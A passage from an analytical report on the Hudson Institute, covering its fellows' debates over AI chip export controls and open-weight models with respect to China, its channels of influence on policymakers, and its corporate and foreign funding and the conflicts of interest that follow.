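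Hsu still wants controls on advanced training systems, on computing clusters large enough to operate at national scale, and on military, surveillance and intelligence uses, so he and Feith agree on more than the titles of their articles suggest. But allowing H200 sales fits poorly with Hsu's position, because the chip's big advantage over the H20 is in training, the stage he wants to control. Washington also cannot directly regulate a cluster inside China, so limiting clusters there would still mean restricting the supply of chips and the machines that make them.

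Hsu's argument about deployment holds only if China has large numbers of adequate chips, and Feith's figures suggest that it does not. The two also disagree about what holds China back. Hsu mentions electricity, but Feith counts energy among China's strengths and can point to Chinese executives who complain about chips. Those executives may exaggerate to win state support, but Hsu offers no comparable evidence for his view.

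Hsu and Feith also explain China's lack of interest in the H200 differently. Hsu thinks Chinese companies do not want to build on American hardware that Washington could cut off again. Feith accepts that Beijing may be protecting Huawei, but suspects some buyers are holding out for Blackwells or already have better chips through smuggling, rental and overseas purchases. The gap in the rules for foreign subsidiaries makes his suspicion more plausible.

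The November rule on remote access is a test case. *The Business Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas Nvidia chips. That would be much more than minor friction for a company that competes by keeping its models current. But it would still be a delay, as Hsu says, and its value to the United States would depend on what American developers did with the time.

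Schiffer (2026) goes further than Hsu, arguing in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. Ryan Fedasiuk (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute is closer to Feith. In *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*, he wants the United States to export advanced compute widely, but not to China.

### What Turkel argued after DeepSeek

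The disagreement at Hudson goes back at least to early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model whose quality surprised American developers. In *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race*, a report from that spring, Turkel blamed loopholes in the controls for China's progress. He wanted the controls to cover all AI chips made with American tools or software, wherever the factory was. He also proposed rewards for whistleblowers, inspections after delivery and criminal liability for American companies that helped buyers evade the rules.

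Yet Turkel opposed the AI Diffusion Rule, which put only 18 countries in its least restricted group and limited well over 100 others, including some NATO members. He warned that buyers who could not get enough Nvidia chips might turn to Huawei, and he wanted the government to reconsider the rule. The administration soon stopped enforcing it. Feith argues that Chinese subsidiaries could buy Blackwells because the administration dropped the rule without replacing it. He agrees that there were good reasons to drop it, so in his account the mistake was to remove the limits on Chinese buyers along with the limits on everyone else.

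Turkel's report also gives a reason to be cautious about forecasts of Chinese weakness. The Commerce Department had asserted that Huawei could not make 7-nanometer chips at scale for its Mate 60 phones, but Huawei then sold at least 30 million of the phones. This does not refute Feith's forecast of a widening gap, because phone chips are much easier to make than competitive AI chips, but it is a reason to check the forecast against what Huawei ships in 2027.

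### Open-weight models

Chip controls cannot recall a model once its developer has published it. Most Chinese labs release their models as open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes a cycle in which low prices and free downloads attract users, whose work improves the models and attracts more users. By March 2026, developers had published more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

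In *America's AI Debate Keeps Returning to the Same Key Question*, Hsu argues that open models should be at the center of American strategy. He reasons that developers choose models that are cheap and easy to adapt, and that if the most popular ones run best on Huawei's chips, customers will buy those chips too. DeepSeek has already adapted versions of its V4 model for Huawei's chips. Hsu wants American companies to release more open models, make them run best on American and allied chips, and supply the software tools that developers need. He still considers targeted controls necessary for the most advanced capabilities.

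Others outside Hudson share his concern. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) warns that the American strategy of betting on frontier models, the most capable ones, could be losing ground to a cheaper alternative. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules penalizing open models would give other countries the lead in them, and that such models are not inherently less secure than closed ones.

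Downloads are an imperfect measure of influence, however. Hsu concedes that reliable market share data are hard to find, and a developer may download a model, try it once and delete it. Companies can also run Qwen on Nvidia chips, so the spread of Chinese models does not necessarily increase sales of Chinese hardware. If the estimates of Huawei's output are right, Huawei will struggle to supply China, let alone other countries.

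Beijing may itself limit the spread of Chinese AI models by restricting foreign access to the most advanced ones. In *China’s AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don’t Panic*, published in the summer of 2026, Hsu wrote that Chinese authorities had reportedly met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about such restrictions. He urged Washington to treat the change as an opening for American models rather than respond with its own ban on Chinese ones. Webster pointed out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that observers had predicted such a crackdown since January 2025, yet the open releases had continued. In October, Fedasiuk still thought China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable, as he wrote in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*.

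In these articles, Hsu does not weigh the drawback that anyone in Beijing, including the military, could also download an American open-weight model. This would give China some of what Feith accuses its labs of taking through distillation. Hsu would not open every frontier model immediately and supports openness "where safety allows", but someone has to decide when a model is weak enough to publish and still strong enough to compete with China's. Nvidia has an interest in a permissive standard, because more people running their own models means more customers for chips. Dille (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang calls for stronger government partnership in surprise conference appearance* that Huang defended open models on December 2, 2026, while Nvidia faced growing scrutiny in Washington.

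The Hudson Institute scheduled a conference for November 2, 2026 on open models, AI governance and military competition with China. The listed speakers included Hsu; Sam Bresnick, who studies Chinese military AI at Georgetown University; and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

### Japan, Taiwan and other partners

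Feith's and Hsu's proposals both depend on allies. China can get around Feith's controls on chipmaking machines as long as Dutch and Japanese companies keep selling it the machines. Hsu's strategy needs foreign customers who prefer American models and chips. Lee (2026) argues in *China's Plan to Win the AI Race in Southeast Asia*, a Hudson memo, that winning such customers in Southeast Asia takes local partnerships and products that suit the region. Lee warns that if the United States does worse than China at this, it will lose the ability to shape how the region uses AI.

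Hudson's Japan Chair works mostly on cooperation. On September 10, 2026, it brought together the chief executives of IBM and Rapidus, a Japanese company trying to make advanced chips, with American and Japanese trade officials (Hudson Institute, *Strengthening the US-Japan Alliance Through Semiconductor and AI Partnerships*, 2026). The MATCH Act, which Feith supports, could put pressure on US-Japan relations because it would let the United States restrict Japanese machines that rely on American technology if Japan did not tighten its own rules.

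According to Hudson Institute's *Japan Chair* page, William Chou joined an October 12 panel on how the United States, Japan and Taiwan could work together on "physical AI", meaning AI that operates machines such as robots and vehicles. Another speaker, Jeremy Chang, heads the Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology in Taipei. Chang had also taken part in a Hudson event on AI cooperation with Taiwan the previous December, according to Hudson Institute's *US-Taiwan AI Cooperation and Challenges* (2025). Feith cites research by Chang's institute on the factories that reportedly make chips for Huawei, and spoke at the institute's forum in Taipei five days before his Senate testimony.

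*Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says* (Fan, 2026) reports that Feith called Taiwan's place in the AI supply chain irreplaceable for the foreseeable future. He said that difficulties such as factory permits might limit Taiwanese companies' efforts to build in the United States. He also said that too little spending on Taiwan's asymmetric defense, the cheap weapons a small force can use against a large one, would be a concern. The American lead in compute thus depends on factories in Taiwan, which is within range of Chinese missiles and which Clark and Patt designed their main hedge force to defend.

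## How Hudson reaches policymakers, and who pays for its work

Clark's hedge forces and Feith's chip bills will have no effect unless the Pentagon or Congress acts on them. Hudson's fellows reach officials by writing studies for them, testifying, taking government jobs and holding events. Companies that sell to the Pentagon help pay for this work, and their executives often speak at the same events as the officials.

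### Studies, testimony and government posts

Commissioned studies give fellows the closest access to policymakers, because the client chose the question and is waiting for the answer. The center's work with DARPA on adaptation is a recent example. But Hudson also takes up ideas that started in government. Mosaic Warfare began at DARPA, under Patt, so DARPA's interest in the idea is not evidence that Hudson persuaded the agency.

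Testimony puts proposals directly before lawmakers. Feith endorsed a package of bills on chips in his June 2026 Senate testimony. Lawmakers had drafted the bills before the hearing, and if Congress passes any of them, he will have been one of many advocates.

Fellows also take government jobs. Hudson Institute's *2024 Annual Report* lists Thomas DiNanno as an adjunct fellow. By the spring of 2026, a colleague writing in *Hudson Insider* (2026), the institute's newsletter for supporters, was citing him as under secretary of state. The institute's *Annual Report 2025* says in its opening letter that several colleagues took positions in the State Department, the National Security Council, the Pentagon and other agencies. A former fellow in office can act on ideas from Hudson, but only as far as the president allows, as Feith found when the administration fired him.

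According to the newsletter, Chou and Sobolik also worked with Representative Rob Wittman, a Virginia Republican, to strengthen the SECURE Minerals Act, which aims to end American dependence on adversaries for critical minerals. Most think tanks make less specific claims of influence, but this one comes from Hudson itself, and the newsletter does not identify what the two fellows changed.

Hudson reported no lobbying in its 2024 tax filing, according to Siviq's *Hudson Institute Inc*, a compilation of data from the filing. Tax law does not count nonpartisan analysis as lobbying, nor technical advice that a congressional committee requests in writing. Hudson can therefore do a good deal of work that an outsider would call influence without having to report it as lobbying.

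### An under secretary and an AI conference

On June 12, 2026, Hudson hosted Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering and its chief technology officer. Patt was to interview him about bringing AI to the battlefield. The event page, Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026), uses the center's own framing, in which adaptation is the central military competition. It also says the Pentagon's new innovation strategy is beginning to produce results on the battlefield, a generous assessment for a think tank to publish about a guest's program before interviewing him about it.

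Michael was late, so an industry panel went first. David Byrd, a fellow at the center, questioned executives from Lockheed Martin, General Atomics and Saronic, which makes autonomous boats. He also questioned the head of the National Spectrum Consortium, a group of more than 300 organizations that develops wireless prototypes for the Pentagon.

Some of what they said complicates the center's argument. Sam Lisbonne of Saronic pointed out that the lessons from Ukraine concern mass as well as adaptation, and that the two conflict because a factory produces most when every unit is the same. Saronic therefore uses a standard hull, which Lisbonne compared to a pickup truck, and lets customers change the sensors, payloads and software. Shawn Venditti of Lockheed Martin recalled a DARPA program on adaptive radar countermeasures that began as an algorithms project. After about two years, the team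 realized it also needed a good way to test whether the system was adapting well.

Joe Kochan, who runs the consortium, complained that the government's rules conflict. Officials want troops to improvise with commercial equipment, but a unit that straps a Starlink satellite terminal to a vehicle bypasses the military's cybersecurity. He said a new security tool had recently been stripping attachments from emails the government sent him. The center's plan for updates within hours would have to get past the same people and tools.

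The event was also a warm-up for the Apex Defense Conference, which Hudson runs with Clarion Defence, an events company. The event page invites companies to ask about sponsorship. Clarion gave Hudson between $20,000 and $49,999 in 2024. Officials and companies have good reasons to meet, since the Pentagon has to know about a product before it can buy it. But companies that sponsor such a conference are paying partly for contact with the officials who attend.

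Hudson's AI conference of November 19, 2025 had a similar mix. According to the advance program, *America's AI Challenge* (Hudson Institute, 2025), attendance was by invitation and the public could watch online. The panels covered the spread of American and Chinese AI, specialized AI beyond the largest models, China's use of AI for political control, and AI on the battlefield. Nine of the 12 listed speakers worked for companies, investors, consultancies or a trade association, including Tarun Chhabra, head of national security at Anthropic. The other three came from RAND, the University of California and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

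Walton moderated the battlefield panel, whose members were Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir; Lorenz Meier, the chief executive of Auterion, which makes software for drones; Matt Cronin of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; and James Mulvenon of the consultancy Pamir. The panel included no serving officer or independent academic. Its members were well placed to explain what the technology can do, but at least three of them worked for firms that sell military technology or invest in it, so they were less likely to ask whether the Pentagon should buy it.

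The Hudson Institute's Center for Defense Concepts and Technology also lists events in 2025 and 2026 with Senators Mark Kelly, Todd Young, John Boozman and Lisa Murkowski. Boozman and Walton discussed protecting American forces and bases from drones. Boozman chairs the subcommittee that funds military construction, which made him an especially useful listener for Walton, but the event shows only that he was willing to talk.

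### What happened to the proposals

Budget reform is the most likely case of the center influencing the Pentagon as a whole. The Pentagon plans its spending about two years ahead and divides it among thousands of budget lines. To move a large sum between lines, officials usually need the approval of four congressional committees. In February 2021, Patt and William Greenwalt, a former Pentagon official and Senate staff member, proposed in a Hudson report that the Pentagon try a more flexible process on a limited scale. That December, Congress created a commission on the budget process. In March 2024, the commission recommended replacing the process with one that would let officials shift money more easily.

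The dates fit, and Ellen Lord, the commission's vice chair, has also served on a Hudson commission on industries critical to national security. But complaints about the budget process are decades old. In 2019, an earlier advisory panel to Congress recommended that the Pentagon manage related weapons programs together as portfolios, and the Pentagon began reorganizing its buyers that way in November 2025. Greenwalt had also worked on acquisition law in the Senate long before he wrote for Hudson. He and Patt plausibly contributed to the reform, but there is no evidence in this sequence that it would have gone differently without them.

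The evidence that Hudson's work on hedge forces influenced the Navy is weaker than the shared name suggests. Clark made the case for these forces to the House in 2023, *Hedging Bets* followed in 2024, and the Navy produced a Hedge Strategy after Admiral Caudle took over in August 2025. But House appropriators had also used the word in June 2023, when they proposed $1 billion for a "hedge portfolio" of cheap, quickly fielded systems. The Navy may have taken the word from Hudson, from Congress or from ordinary English, and Caudle uses it much more broadly than the center does.

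The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for putting new commercial AI models into use within 30 days of their public release, which resembles Adaptation in Contact. *The Quick and the Dead* came out two months later, so it cannot have influenced the strategy, though Clark and his colleagues may have done so through earlier work or private briefings. When the center and Michael praised fast adaptation in June, they may each have reached that view by watching Ukraine.

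In his 2025 report on AI chips, Turkel opposed the AI Diffusion Rule and asked for tighter limits on chip sales to China. The administration soon stopped enforcing the rule, but it then loosened the limits on sales to China. Anyone who looked only at the Diffusion Rule would think that Turkel had influence with the administration. A simpler explanation is that officials wanted to sell more chips, so they did what he suggested only when it meant fewer restrictions.

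### Where the money comes from

According to its annual report, the institute had revenue of $32.9 million in 2024 and spent $26.7 million, 64 percent of it on national security. Investments produced 44 percent of the revenue. Individuals gave 24 percent, foundations 17 percent, corporations 15 percent and governments 1 percent. Corporations gave about $4.9 million, roughly a quarter of the revenue that did not come from investments.

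ProPublica's *Hudson Institute Inc*, which reproduces figures from the institute's tax filings, shows revenue of only $22.7 million for the same year and a deficit of $3.7 million. Most of the difference comes from gains on investments Hudson had not sold, which the tax form leaves out of revenue. In 2025, revenue rose to about $67 million while spending was about $24.5 million, so the shares for 2024 may no longer describe Hudson's income well.

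Hudson publishes its donors' names in brackets, without exact amounts. The list for 2024 includes these companies and public bodies:

| Gift | Defense business | Other technology | Governments and public bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 or more | Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Strategic Analysis | NEC, Qualcomm | Taiwan's representative office in the US, Japan External Trade Organization |
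| $50,000–$99,999 | Boeing, General Dynamics, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, Ursa Major | Ericsson, Meta | Embassy of Estonia, Korea Foundation |
| $20,000–$49,999 | Epirus, Palantir | Hitachi, InterDigital, Tokyo Electron | Japan's foreign ministry |
| $5,000–$19,999 | American Rheinmetall, General Dynamics Electric Boat, Huntington Ingalls | Mitsubishi Electric | |

The lower limits of the defense companies' donation brackets add up to $555,000, or about 3 percent of the $18.3 million in contributions on the tax filing. The actual total could be several times as large, because the top bracket has no upper limit, but it must be well below the corporate total of $4.9 million, which also includes gifts from companies such as Walmart, Philip Morris International and All Nippon Airways. Nvidia, the company with the most to lose from Feith's proposals, is not on the list.

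Most of Hudson's research contracts in the 1960s were federal, but government money made up 1 percent of its revenue in 2024. Its Pentagon studies therefore either brought in very little that year or were funded through a company, with the money counted as corporate.

Some large gifts have nothing to do with weapons or AI. Grantable's *Hudson Institute Inc*, which adds up grants from tax filings, ranks the Good Ventures Foundation first among donors, with $6.55 million from 2022 to 2024. The foundation gave its 2023 grant for the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, according to Granted AI's *Hudson Institute Inc*. Grantable also lists $4.5 million from Vanguard Charitable and $1.9 million from the National Philanthropic Trust. Both manage donor-advised funds, which let a person recommend a gift without being named in the public filing, so the source of that $6.4 million is hard to trace.

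Donors who belong to Hudson's Chairman's Advisory Board or Corporate Advisory Council receive off-the-record briefings every two months. In 2024, they heard from Hudson fellows, including Clark, and from Senators Susan Collins, Tom Cotton and Bill Hagerty.

### Advisers, trustees and Palantir

The center has had ties to the defense industry since it opened in 2020. Hudson Institute's *About the Center for Defense Concepts and Technology* lists its founding advisory board, which included Christian Brose, chief strategy officer of the autonomous weapons maker Anduril; William Conley, chief technology officer of Mercury Systems; Tony Ierardi, a retired general at the military software company Rebellion Defense; and Jonathan Greenert, a former chief of naval operations. They knew how Pentagon purchasing works, and several worked for companies that stood to gain if the Pentagon bought more software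 and uncrewed systems, as the center recommends.

Palantir has closer ties to Hudson. The 2024 tax filing lists Sankar on Hudson's board of trustees, and the newsletter still listed him as a trustee in the spring of 2026. He personally gave at least $100,000 in 2024, in addition to Palantir's gift. Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on competition with China, is both a distinguished fellow at Hudson and Palantir's head of defense. On November 11, 2025, Hudson gave its Herman Kahn Award to Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, and it published the remarks by Karp and by Sankar, who introduced him (Hudson Institute, 2025).

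The software Palantir sells to the military combines data and helps commanders choose targets, which is close to what the center says the Pentagon needs. At another event, on the future of defense innovation, Hudson brought Sankar and Palantir cofounder Joe Lonsdale together with Senator Cotton and Richard Berger, the budget director of the Senate Armed Services Committee. Because Sankar is a Hudson trustee as well as a Palantir executive, he can reach such people without looking like a salesman.

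Linden Blue, vice chairman of General Atomics, which makes the Reaper drone, was also a Hudson trustee in 2024. His brother Neal, who runs the company, gave Hudson at least $100,000. In 2026, a General Atomics executive was on the panel at the Michael event.

### Does the money shape the advice?

Critics of such funding say think tanks paid by arms makers tend to recommend those companies' products. Hudson provides a clear example. In 2016, *The New York Times* reported that Huntington Ingalls, the only builder of American aircraft carriers, had helped pay for a Hudson analysis that favored more money for carriers. The House Armed Services Committee received the analysis with no mention of the company's support. Hudson called the omission a mistake.

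*The Intercept* reported in 2021 that Hudson had taken about $2.24 million from American defense contractors since 2019 and also had a Pentagon contract for a report on aircraft defense. Ben Freeman, then at the Center for International Policy, said that an organization with such funding has a conflict of interest when it calls for more Pentagon spending and should disclose that conflict. Freeman has since helped create the Think Tank Funding Tracker at the Quincy Institute, which favors a more restrained foreign policy. The tracker lets users look up how much each think tank takes from each foreign government, according to the Human Rights Foundation's *A Known Unknown*.

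Foreign money raises the same problem. *The American Prospect* found that Taiwan's representative office gave Hudson more than $100,000 in 2018, and that Hudson researchers who argued for closer ties with Taiwan did not mention the funding in the articles the magazine examined. The office was in the top donor bracket again in 2024, when the center's main scenario for hedge forces was the defense of Taiwan. Readers should know about the gift, but it doesn't discredit the scenario, since many analysts with no Taiwanese funding also worry about an invasion.

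Hudson refuses contributions from nondemocratic governments and their citizens. Its conflict-of-interest policy requires trustees, officers and key employees to disclose relevant financial interests every year, and a board committee oversees compliance. These rules are worth having, but the disclosures go to the institute. A congressional aide reading a report on command software would learn more from a line on the first page naming Palantir as a Hudson donor and the company's chief technology officer as a trustee.

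Some of the fellows' advice goes against donors' interests. Clark has suggested using small ships and uncrewed vehicles where the Navy once sent a carrier, which would hurt Huntington Ingalls. He was already criticizing large, expensive ships and aircraft before he came to Hudson, so its donors did not give him the idea. Feith wants Congress to pass the MATCH Act, which could cost Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chipmaking machines, some of its sales to China.

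The hedge force threatens the older contractors less than it first appears to, because it would leave much of the general-purpose force in place. Lockheed Martin could keep selling fighters while Anduril and Saronic sold drones. Hardly any defense-industry donor would lose from that combination, although taxpayers might. Companies probably have less influence on what Clark thinks than on which analysts get staff and conferences to develop and promote their ideas. An equally able analyst who wanted the Pentagon to buy less of everything would have trouble finding a sponsor in the same industry.
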